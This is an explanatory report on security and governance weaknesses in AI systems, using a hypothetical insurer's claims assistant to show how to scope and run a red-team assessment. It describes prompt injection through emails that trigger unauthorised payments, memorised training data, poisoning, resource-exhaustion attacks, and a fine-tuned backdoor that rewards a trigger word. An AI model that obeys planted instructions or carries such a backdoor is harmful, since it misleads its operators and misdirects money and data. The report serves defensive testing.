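# Confidentiality, integrity and governance weaknesses in AI systems: how they differ from conventional software flaws and how to test for them

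## What an AI system consists of and what can go wrong with it

An AI system is software built around a model, a learned component that turns an input into an output. The software can have any fault found in conventional software, such as a missing access check or a password left in a public file. The model adds others because its behaviour comes from training on data, not from code a programmer wrote, and even its developers can only partly predict it. The model may reproduce private text from its training data, or a sentence buried in an email may change what it does. The organisation may also have made nobody responsible for noticing when the model goes wrong.

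A hypothetical insurer has a claims assistant, a language-model system that reads incoming email and can approve payments of up to £500. The insurer bought a general-purpose model from a supplier and trained it further on 200,000 of its own past claim letters.

### From training data to operators

The first component of an AI system is its training data. For a large language model, this is text, mostly from the internet, and there is too much of it for any team of people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

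Training turns that text into a model. A program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts a huge set of numbers so that the guess would have been slightly better. Those numbers, called weights (the "parameters" of the estimate above), determine what the model does. They are stored in files that someone can copy, alter or steal, but nobody can tell by reading the files what the model learned from any particular document.

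Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The supplier typically fine-tunes a text predictor to behave like a helpful assistant, using ideal answers that people wrote and people's rankings of competing answers. The insurer then fine-tuned the model again on the claim letters. Those letters contain names, injuries and bank details, so the weights may now also hold some of these.

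The remaining parts are added when someone builds the model into an application, and they do not change the weights. System instructions (often called the system prompt) are text the operator places before every conversation that sets out which claims the assistant may pay, what tone to use and when to pass a case to a person. Retrieved documents are material, such as the customer's policy, that the software looks up and adds to the model's input while it runs. Tools are functions that the software executes when the model's output calls for them. For the claims assistant, the important one approves payments. An agent is a system that runs in a loop, feeding the result of each tool call back to the model. Logs record inputs, outputs and which tools ran. Operators are the people who write the instructions, grant access to the tools, read the logs and can switch the system off.

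Several organisations usually own parts of this chain, and Vassilev and colleagues note that such a split is more common with generative AI than with older predictive systems. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative systems component by component. They judged that weaknesses in training data carry the greatest overall risk, and that the places where outside text enters a running system are also major points of exposure. This split matters because the insurer controls its own claim letters and inbox but has never seen the supplier's training data, and probably never will.

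### One stream of tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a special end marker or reaches a limit the operator set. A one-page claim letter takes several hundred rounds.

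The model receives the system instructions, the retrieved policy, the customer's email and the half-finished reply as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the sections and train a model to give some of them priority, but the labels are tokens too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. A stranger's email can therefore steer the claims assistant much as the insurer's own instructions do, an attack known as prompt injection.

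### Confidentiality, integrity and governance

Information security usually classifies harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's glossary entry for *security objective* lists only these three terms, and the U.S. Code defines them in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

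The triad also applies to AI systems, though its definitions need some adjustment. A confidentiality weakness lets someone learn training data, weights, instructions or users' data that they are not entitled to. For example, a claims assistant has this weakness if a stranger can type the opening line of an old claim letter and the assistant completes it with a real claimant's address. An integrity weakness lets someone without authority change what the system does, through its training, its files or its inputs. An attacker could exploit one by sending an email whose hidden text gets a £450 payment approved.

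A governance weakness is a gap in the rules on who may instruct, change or stop the system, in its records, or in the assignment of responsibility for answering for its failures and reporting them. Suppose a well-meaning manager edits the system instructions on a Friday to make the assistant "more generous", and approvals double over the weekend. The log contains the letters sent but not the version of the instructions in force, and three departments each believe another is responsible for the system.

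Sorting weaknesses into confidentiality, integrity and governance is a working scheme for organising tests, not an established standard. The closest official comparison is the NIST taxonomy, which classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: breaking availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. In that taxonomy, "privacy" means nearly the same as "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field has tended to use "privacy" for both extracting a model's weights and exposing the data behind it.

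Misuse means getting round the owner's restrictions on how a system is used, for example to obtain harmful instructions from a public chatbot. It fits awkwardly in the working scheme, which counts it as an integrity weakness because the user changes what the system does without authority. That classification leaves out who is harmed. When an email triggers a false payment, the insurer loses money, whereas the victim of misuse may be a third party who has never used the system. The categories in both schemes describe outcomes rather than techniques, which is why NIST's index lists prompt injection under all four objectives.

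The working scheme has no separate category for availability, although AI systems have a version of the problem that ordinary software lacks. Each extra token requires another run of the model, so an input that provokes a very long output wastes time and money. Researchers described "sponge examples", inputs built to maximise computation, in 2021, and *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports an effect of up to 6,000 times on energy use and delay in real-world translation services. Newer attacks target reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. According to *BenchOverflow* (2026), one such attack hid decoy puzzles in outside content and slowed models down 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another, but ordinary prompts with no attacker behind them can also cause runaway output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,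 describes a backdoor planted during training that lengthens outputs, and an attack that flips individual bits in the stored weights. Several methods produce gibberish prompts, which a simple filter detects, according to *ReasoningBomb* (2026). Damage from overload can be harder to recognise, because a generative service under strain may switch to a smaller model or skip retrieval instead of failing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this makes an availability incident look like a quality incident. The basic defences are familiar limits on output length, requests per user and spending, and tests for integrity weaknesses should already cover attacks that plant text or tamper with weights.

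### Why governance belongs in the list

There is a reasonable case for leaving the triad as it is. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, fit eleven types of attack into it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that the triad remains the most meaningful frame for the safety of AI as well as its security. Both works, however, are about threats from adversaries, which the triad handles well.

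The manager's Friday edit involved no adversary. She had access, she exposed no secret, and the model followed its instructions. The NIST taxonomy would not include the event, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur outside adversarial use. US law is broader. Under the U.S. Code, an "incident" in a federal information system includes a violation of law or security policy, even if it does not threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also goes beyond these three properties, adding authenticity (whether anyone can tell that an output is synthetic), non-repudiation (whether anyone can prove that an interaction took place) and accountability across the companies that supply and deploy a system. Non-repudiation and accountability overlap heavily with governance as defined above.

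Adding governance as a category creates overlap. Confidentiality and integrity are properties of a system that someone can violate, while governance weaknesses are gaps in an organisation, so a single event can easily involve both. If a hidden instruction gets a payment approved and the log doesn't record why, the insurer has an integrity weakness and a governance weakness. It should record them separately because they need different repairs. Changing how the assistant handles email won't fix the log. To fix the log, David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls.

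### What a red team does

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. According to NIST's *red team* entry, which comes from a 2022 US national-security glossary, the purpose is also to improve defence by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The team must be authorised, and before it starts, it agrees written rules of engagement with the system's owner. These set out what the team may touch, when it must stop and whom it must tell. For a claims assistant that can send real money, the rules need to cover the payment tool.

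The work starts from a goal, such as getting a payment approved for a nonexistent claim. The team sends an email, watches what the assistant does, then changes the email and tries again. If the emails don't work, the team tries the retrieved documents instead. A finding consists of a weakness the team has demonstrated and the evidence for it.

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring method. HarmBench, for example, measures how often attempts to get past a model's restrictions succeed, and AgentDojo measures how often instructions planted in tool results hijack an agent. Because the test stays the same, its scores can be compared between models and over time, but it contains nothing about this insurer's inbox or its £500 limit. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team describes its work as going beyond model-level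 benchmarks by emulating real attacks on whole systems.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most AI red teaming focuses narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglects the wider system of people and processes. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt practices from the older field of cyber red teaming, including simulating realistic adversaries and setting formal rules of engagement.

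A compliance audit compares an organisation's documents and controls with a written requirement. An auditor might check whether the insurer keeps logs for the required period and has named an owner for the claims assistant, and the insurer could pass both checks. A red team would stage an incident to test whether that owner can work out what happened from the logs and stop the system in time. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) calls this governance red teaming, a test of whether oversight works under adversarial conditions, and distinguishes it from AI red teaming, which tries to draw unsafe outputs from a model.

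A red team's failure to find flaws does not show that a system is safe. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations, including expert red teaming, may miss flaws that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. The result also applies only at the time of the test, since new attack methods appear and developers keep changing their models.

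## Telling an AI-specific weakness from a conventional flaw

How to repair a weakness that a red team finds depends on its cause. Suppose the claims assistant's website shows any customer's file to anyone who changes a number in the address bar. A programmer can add the missing access check in an afternoon. But if the assistant recites a claimant's home address because the model learned it in training, there is no line of code to correct.

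The missing check is a conventional flaw, meaning a mistake in code, configuration or access control that could occur in software without a model. The recited address is an AI-specific weakness, which comes from learned behaviour, or from how people manage that behaviour, and remains even when the surrounding code is correct. Both examples are confidentiality weaknesses, so whether a weakness is conventional or AI-specific is a separate question from whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or governance.

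### Learned behaviour and written code

A programmer who writes a payment limit knows what it should do, and a colleague can check the code against that intention, but nobody wrote the rule by which a model turns a particular email into a particular reply. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) traces AI vulnerabilities to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which developers often can't predict before training the model. The paper reports on a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held to compare AI vulnerabilities with ordinary ones.

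Without a written statement of what the system is intended to do, it can also be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. A person who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder is manipulating the system's input, but this may be an attack or something the developers should have expected.

A language model's outputs also vary between runs, because the surrounding software usually picks each token partly at random. The same email might produce a refusal in one run and a payment in the next. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing only failures. The operator can switch off the random choice, but rewording the email or updating the model may still change the result. Musser and colleagues point out that some organisations retrain continuously or run many locally fine-tuned copies, and that neither attacks nor defences transfer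 reliably between versions.

A developer can usually trace a failure in ordinary software to the line of code responsible, but a model's weights contain no such line. Sinha and colleagues list this opacity among the properties that distinguish AI systems, along with failures that people don't predict. Common conventional flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control. However, a conventional program can also be opaque if it is supplied without its source code.

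A small code change often fixes a conventional flaw, but repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary work. Sometimes no repair is feasible. Image classifiers have been vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, for more than a decade, and Sinha and colleagues see little progress against them. Musser and colleagues expected that developers would more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and try to limit the damage.

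### RAND's 31 classes

The July 2026 study by Alhajjar and colleagues at the research organisation RAND started from the architecture of generative systems instead of a list of attacks. The researchers followed a system from its training data, through tokenisation (splitting text into the units a model processes) and the layers of the transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models), to the interfaces where users and other software reach it. They mapped where and how weaknesses arise at each stage. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability and concluded that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

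They rated training data as the riskiest component because poisoned or unverified data can introduce a weakness during development that carries over to every deployment. The exposed entry points for outside text include the context window, which holds all the text a model receives at once, and the retrieval system that adds documents to it.

RAND calls many of the classes only partly patchable because they arise from the data, the architecture and the training objective. A model that learns from text can learn from bad text, and one that follows instructions in its context window can follow instructions from the wrong person. A supplier can block known attacks without removing these properties, so a weakness may persist from one version to the next. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend restricting what the system can do, checking where data came from and monitoring for exploitation, though they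 expect these controls to reduce many of the weaknesses without eliminating them. They also acknowledge that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing persist in the same way.

A much shorter list comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. In its April 2026 version, CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries:

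- poor handling of adversarial changes to the input of a recognition system
- poor validation of a generative model's output
- failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt
- insecure settings for running a model

RAND worked through components and CWE classifies insecure behaviour, so the gap between four and 31 doesn't show that either list is wrong. CWE's editors say that it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. A team that finds a problem in an AI system therefore shouldn't assume that the model caused it.

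### Three questions for sorting a finding

A red team can sort most findings by asking three questions:

1. Would the problem remain if all the code were correct?
2. Would a code change remove it?
3. Does it recur every time?

This is a working test, not an established standard. "Code" includes configuration and access settings. "Remove" means making the problem impossible, so a filter that catches only some instances doesn't count. The answers to the three questions are yes, no, no for a clear AI-specific weakness and no, yes, yes for a clear conventional flaw.

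| Finding | Remains if the code is correct? | Would a code change remove it? | Recurs every time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read the storage folder that holds the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Conventional |
| A model file runs code when someone loads it | No | Yes | Yes | Conventional |
| The model recites a customer's address | Yes | No | No | AI-specific |
| An email redirects the assistant | Yes | Partly | No | Mixed |

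The storage folder's permissions are a conventional flaw, even though the folder contains the most distinctive part of the AI system. Correcting them fixes the flaw. The consequences are less ordinary, because someone who has copied the weights can probe them for claim letters where the insurer can't see or limit the attempts, and restricting access to the folder won't recover the copy. The Google report *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes a similar theft, in which an attacker phishes an engineer, moves through the company's network and copies the model. The report classifies this as a typical attack, not an AI-specific one.

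The code hidden in the model file would still run if you replaced all the weights with random numbers, so the problem doesn't depend on what the model learned. A safer file format or loading mode removes it. The loading software may have worked as its designers intended, so "correct" has to cover the design as well as the programming.

The answers for the recited address hold only if the team has traced where the address came from. To trace it, the team can switch off document retrieval, start a fresh conversation and ask again several times. If the address no longer appears, the software probably fetched another customer's document, which is an ordinary access failure. If it still appears and matches a real claim letter, the model has probably memorised it. The insurer could filter addresses out of outgoing letters, but that would also remove legitimate addresses, and the model would still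 hold the memorised text.

The redirected assistant has both an AI-specific weakness and a conventional flaw. The model follows the email because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and correcting the surrounding code doesn't change that. If the payment function pays whatever the model requests without checking that the claim exists, a programmer can stop payments on invented claims by adding the check. An email could still get the assistant to approve a payment on a real claim or send a misleading letter. The red team should record two findings, that the model follows strangers' instructions and that the payment function doesn't verify the model's requests, because they need separate repairs.

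### Where the answers conflict

Real software has had the same combination of problems. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to data and tools. A mathematics component passed the model's output to a Python function that executes any code it receives, so anyone who could steer that output could run code on the machine. Removing the function prevents this attack, but an attacker could still get the model to write harmful code.

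Such cases make counts of AI vulnerabilities hard to interpret. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "LLM-in-the-loop" for vulnerabilities that arise from a language model's involvement, and reports that earlier studies typically grouped them with flaws in ordinary software logic. CWE's list presents a related difficulty because two of its four entries, poor validation of output and insecure settings, describe mistakes in the code or configuration around a model. These mistakes can occur only in AI products, but correct code would prevent them, so they would not count as purely AI-specific under the sorting test.

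Whether a failure recurs is the least reliable of the three questions. Fabian and Crisp imagine a student secretly fine-tuning an essay-grading model to give the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and it may work every time even though its cause lies in the weights. An ordinary timing error, such as one caused by two requests to pay the same claim arriving at the same instant, may show up only once in a thousand attempts. Recurrence is more useful for deciding how often to repeat a test than for identifying the kind of weakness the team has found.

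The essay grader also shows how a conventional flaw can leave an AI-specific weakness behind. In Fabian and Crisp's example, the developers had defended against prompt injection but had forgotten to restrict access to the model. Restricting access now would stop the next student, but the model would go on rewarding "Serendipity" until someone retrained it or restored an earlier copy of its weights.

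Governance weaknesses are harder to classify. When the insurer's manager edited the system instructions on a Friday, the code worked as designed. A programmer could make the software save every version of the instructions and require a second person to approve each edit. That looks like a conventional repair, but no code change would settle which of the three departments is responsible for the system. Many companies already require approval for changes to code. They may not apply those rules to system instructions, because the instructions are written in plain English and look like an office document, even though editing them changes what the system does.

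### Whether AI flaws need separate institutions

Some people would go beyond sorting AI flaws and create separate institutions for them, a position Sinha and colleagues describe and reject. Its supporters want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities, and separate bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. *Position* (2024) proposes something narrower, a dedicated taxonomy for reporting AI security incidents. A related debate is whether AI weaknesses should receive CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known software vulnerabilities.

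This view has some merit. A disclosure process that gives a company 90 days to release a patch is of limited use when no patch will ever come. Someone who reports a prompt injection may also need to contact the model's supplier and many companies that use the model, none of which can remove the weakness alone.

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers use whichever flaw is easiest to exploit, whatever its kind. A thief who wants the insurer's money will use a stolen password or a hidden sentence in an email, whichever is easier. A team that tests only the model or only the software will miss one of these routes. Testing both separately isn't enough, since components that are secure on their own can still interact in ways that make the whole system insecure. With proper controls, an organisation can also build a secure system from insecure components.

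They support this with a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber red-team papers recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI red-team papers recorded scanning a system or exploiting a conventional flaw. The review covers only publications, so working teams may be less divided than it suggests.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that unpatchable flaws are not new. Spectre is a class of vulnerability in modern processors, which guess what a program will do next and start the work early. This leaves traces that an attacker can use to recover secret data, and there is no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic, is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry patches specific attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out and adds more layers of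 defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend handling unpatchable AI weaknesses similarly, treating each as a class and recording individual instances separately.

These precedents show that existing institutions can cope with a permanent flaw, but not that they could cope if such flaws were common. Sinha and colleagues accept that most conventional vulnerabilities have feasible fixes, while many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have none. They also say that disclosure may need longer timelines and coordination among more parties, which partly addresses the other side's concern. Their argument therefore supports joint testing more strongly than it supports leaving disclosure as it is.

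The 2022 workshop reached a similar position. Musser and colleagues did not regard vulnerabilities in deep learning, the method behind current language models, as different in kind from other vulnerabilities. They advised researchers and companies to experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI, and saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws. CWE's editors also play down the distinction between AI and conventional weaknesses, because they define most weaknesses by the insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data.

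### Which route an attacker would take

In July 2023, Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, and they advised adding AI-specific exercises to traditional red teaming without replacing it. This was a forecast rather than a count of incidents, but they had run such exercises at Google.

Much academic work on attacking AI uses gradients, which measure how a model's output changes with small changes to its input, to calculate an alteration that will fool the model. Smith and Ingram say that a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical, provided that the attacker already has access to the computers involved. This access matters because an intruder who can overwrite the model's files does not need to calculate such an alteration.

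Earlier work at RAND supports their doubts about the academic attacks. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US Department of Defense AI systems. They judged many of them infeasible because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and deliver the attack in an impractical way.

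Those objections are much weaker for prompt injection. An attacker can write the instruction in ordinary English and send it to the claims inbox without calculating a gradient or breaking into anything. The evidence for the conventional route is therefore stronger for an image classifier on a closed network than for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

An attacker can also combine conventional and AI-specific weaknesses. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that a conventional vulnerability can be the entry point for an attack on the AI, and that an AI vulnerability can make a conventional breach worse. An intruder with access to the insurer's claim letters could alter them before the next round of fine-tuning. Conversely, an outsider with no password could use an email to redirect the assistant, which already has permission to read policies and approve payments.

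### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written the distinction into law. Article 15 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that covers sensitive uses such as employment and credit assessment as well as AI inside certain regulated products. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the measures taken must also address "AI specific vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

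- data poisoning, the manipulation of training data
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The Act thus covers AI-specific weaknesses under a general cybersecurity duty rather than a separate regime. The insurer's open storage folder would fall under that duty if its assistant counted as high-risk. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a malicious email arguably fits its wording on "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The manager's Friday edit fits poorly because she was neither unauthorised nor a third party. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

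The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery.

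## Scoping an assessment that covers all three kinds of weakness

Before a red team tests anything, it has to decide what to attack, what access it needs and how long to spend on each part. Cyber red teams call this stage pre-engagement. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 AI red-teaming papers with cyber ones. All 99 described an attack on an AI component, but none described pre-engagement work or vulnerability analysis (working out which weaknesses an attacker could use).

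Someone who learned the job from these papers would know many ways to attack a model and have little help in choosing between them.

A workable order is to list the assets, name the adversaries and their access, choose goals, agree the rules of engagement, assign people and then divide the time.

### The claims assistant and its parts

*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) recommends starting with an inventory of every component, which it calls an AI bill of materials. It covers data sources, models and their versions, the environment they run in and any applications that connect to them. A tester can then look up known attacks on each item.

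When a customer writes to the claims inbox, the insurer's claims assistant software starts a new conversation with the model. The software puts the system instructions first, then the customer's policy and earlier correspondence, then the new email. The model drafts a reply and can call tools that send a letter, approve a payment of up to £500 or pass the case to a human claims handler, who deals with larger payments.

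The insurer runs the model on its own rented servers, so it holds a copy of the weights. The claims department writes the system instructions, the IT department runs the software and the compliance department reads the logs. Each of these departments believes another is responsible for the assistant.

That gives eight parts to test: the claim letters, the weights, the system instructions, the retrieved documents, the incoming email, the payment tool, the logs and the operators. The inventory should also list the ordinary software libraries the system depends on, which are easy to forget because people rarely think of them as AI.

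### Adversaries and their access

Cyber red teams usually model the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this step and so overlook easier ways to achieve the same goal. For instance, some researchers who try to get chatbots to produce forbidden content never check whether a web search would find it.

For the insurer, the obvious adversary is a fraudster with an email account. Others are a stranger who wants a claimant's medical details, an employee who can open the folder of claim letters, and someone at a supplier who can alter a model file before delivery. The plan also needs to cover the well-meaning manager who edited the system instructions. The red team's access determines what it can learn about each of these people.

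With public access, a tester can send emails and read the replies. That is enough for several published attacks on language models in which the attacker only had to supply input, according to AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), which records the access each attack assumed. These include attacks that leak training data, expose retrieved documents or bypass safeguards. Other attacks, such as copying a model's behaviour by studying its outputs, need a very large number of queries, which the insurer could notice or limit.

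Results from testing through public access are hard to interpret. If the assistant never produces a claimant's address, the tester can't tell whether the address is missing from the weights or whether the right email would have drawn it out. If an address does appear, the tester can't easily check that it is real. Public access also reveals little about governance, apart from whether anyone answers when an outsider reports a problem.

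With internal access to the weights and data, the team can settle some of these questions. It can compare the assistant's output with the actual letters and run thousands of queries on a private copy. It can also try attacks that need the model's internal values, such as those that infer general properties of the training set. But a fraudster may not be able to repeat an attack that relied on such access, so the team should record the access it used beside every finding. When a team can't get the model itself, Harguess and Ward suggest building a substitute that behaves similarly and developing the attack on that. The team must then try the attack on the real system, because attacks often fail to transfer between models.

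The team couldn't investigate the manager's Friday edit with either kind of access, because the system instructions are stored outside the weights and a copy of the model doesn't record who changed them. For that, it needs access to staff and records, so that it can interview the three departments and read the change history, the supplier's contract and past incident reports. It can also ask who is able to switch the assistant off at two in the morning, then ring that person at that hour to check. But interviews won't show whether the model has memorised an address, so the team needs all three kinds of access to cover all three kinds of weakness.

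### Goals and a way to record attacks

A goal such as "test the assistant's security" never tells the team when to stop. Harguess and Ward advise fixing an objective at the start and judging the result against it. The insurer could choose one goal for each kind of weakness:

- recover a real claimant's details without being entitled to them
- get a payment approved for an invented claim
- find out whether staff can trace and reverse a harmful change to the instructions within one working day

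Microsoft's AI red team uses a standard format to record the system under test, the actor the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be malicious, so the format can also cover an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. It could also cover the Friday edit, with the manager as the actor, the lack of an approval step as the weakness and the doubled approvals as the impact.

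The team drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 products. The most important for scoping is to start with what the system can do and where people use it, because the same model poses different risks in a writing aid and in a payment system. The team also found that attackers rarely need to calculate gradients, since simple methods often work. Automation broadens testing, it found, but people still have to judge the results, especially where harm depends on language, culture or specialist knowledge. It describes harms such as bias as widespread and hard to measure, and it doesn't expect the work of securing AI systems ever to be finished.

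The team's remaining security lesson is that language models amplify existing risks as well as adding new ones. In one case, a video-processing service built on generative AI used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file and potentially reached the service's internal resources. An update can remove this conventional flaw, but a team that tested only the model would have missed it. Microsoft's lessons come from case studies of its own products, so they are better evidence that such flaws occur than of how common they are.

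### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement authorize the planned tests. According to Sinha and colleagues, these rules should cover the scope, the threat model, legal matters, what testers must not do, and the timetable for fixing and publishing what the team finds. The host should also say which results it wants, protect testers who act in good faith, and settle who will tell other affected companies.

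For the claims assistant, the rules could include the following:

- Test payments go only to an account the insurer owns, with a total limit of £100.
- A tester who sees a real claimant's details saves the minimum needed as evidence and tells a named privacy officer the same day.
- Emails from the assistant can reach only addresses on an approved list.
- One named person at the insurer can halt the test at any hour, and so can any tester.
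- Nobody changes the model or its instructions during the test without telling the team.

The insurer can't give every permission the assessment needs. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often fail to protect good-faith security research. The supplier's licence may forbid attempts to get past the model's restrictions, even when the model runs on the insurer's own servers, so the insurer should get the supplier's written consent.

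Harguess and Ward say that testers usually attack a staging environment, a separate copy of the system, to avoid damaging the live one. That suits the email and payment tests but works badly for governance, because a staging copy has no compliance officer reading its logs and no handler who might notice that approvals have doubled. The insurer could run most attacks on the copy and a few harmless ones on the live system, telling only two or three senior people the date.

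The rules also protect people who never agreed to take part. Sinha and colleagues describe red lines for testers as a way to prevent incidental losses, which can affect outsiders as well as the insurer. If someone set up the staging copy and forgot to disconnect it from the live email server, the assistant would email real people while the testers believed they were working in a closed system.

The insurer needs a technical block on outgoing traffic, because a written boundary doesn't restrain a model that has a working connection to the outside world. Someone who didn't build the test should check the block before the first run. The team should also review outgoing connections every day, so that a mistake doesn't go unnoticed for months. The rules should specify who will contact any outsider the test reaches, and how soon. That outsider could easily be a real claimant who receives a letter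 refusing a claim she never made.

### Who should do the testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming has drifted from its purpose. It traces the practice from the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, through the Cold War, to the US military's later training in how to challenge a plan's assumptions. In that tradition, a red team could question the plan itself before anyone carried it out. According to the paper, most AI red teams instead receive a finished model and look for prompts that make it misbehave.

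The paper proposes testing at two levels. At the model level, the team would look for the model's limits and unexpected behaviour. At the system level, it would examine seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice a gradual decline, and at retirement it would look for personal data left in backups. The paper recommends involving lawyers, policy specialists, managers and experts in the relevant field, because engineers are poorly placed to spot some of these problems.

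The comparison of 99 AI papers supports the claim that testing concentrates on models, although it can't account for unpublished testing. Microsoft's work on whole products is at least a partial exception. The proposal is untested, and the paper concedes that it would be difficult to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to probabilistic systems. It also uses the term "red teaming" very broadly. If the term includes deciding whether to build a product, red teaming becomes hard to distinguish from good management.

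The insurer can adopt part of the idea. Its assistant is already running, so a debate about inception would come late, but the questions about maintenance and leftover data still apply. Three people would be enough for a small assessment: someone who knows language models, a conventional security tester and someone who has worked in claims and knows how approvals really happen. The first two should work together on the email and payment tests, in line with the case for joining AI and cyber red teams. Some of the letters describe serious injuries or deaths, and testers who will read many of them should know that before they agree to the work.

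### Thirty tester-days

A tester-day is one person working for one day, so three people working ten days each provide 30 tester-days. Planning and writing up take additional time. To divide the testing time, the team can draw a table with the system's parts as rows and the three kinds of weakness as columns.

Filling the table from a published list of attacks could leave out governance. Kiribuchi and colleagues offer their eleven types for use in red-team exercises. AISI Japan's second edition, published in April 2026, has twelve. It adds knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the documents a system retrieves. AISI Japan links the twelve types to 15 impacts and sorts those by confidentiality, integrity and availability, with no category for governance.

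The closest entry is "failure of unlearning", in which poisoned training data stops a developer from removing particular examples from a model. An insurer that had promised to delete a customer's letter would be accountable for that failure, but the institute classifies it as a loss of availability. The list has this gap because the institute collects attacks from research papers. For the second edition, it reviewed the 2025 papers of four security conferences, and researchers don't submit papers to those conferences about three departments that each think another is in charge. A team that used only this list would not examine the Friday edit.

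The table below gives one weakness for each cell, with the number of tester-days in brackets.

| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Governance | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim letters | The model recites a claimant's details (3) | Someone altered letters before training (2) | Nobody knows which letters went into training (1) | 6 |
| Weights | Someone copies the model (1) | The supplier's files contain a backdoor (2) | Nobody approves new versions (1) | 4 |
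| System instructions | A stranger obtains the text (1) | An outsider edits the text (0) | Staff edit the text without approval or a record (2) | 3 |
| Retrieved documents | A reply reveals another customer's policy (2) | Planted text changes later replies (2) | Stored documents have no owner (0) | 4 |
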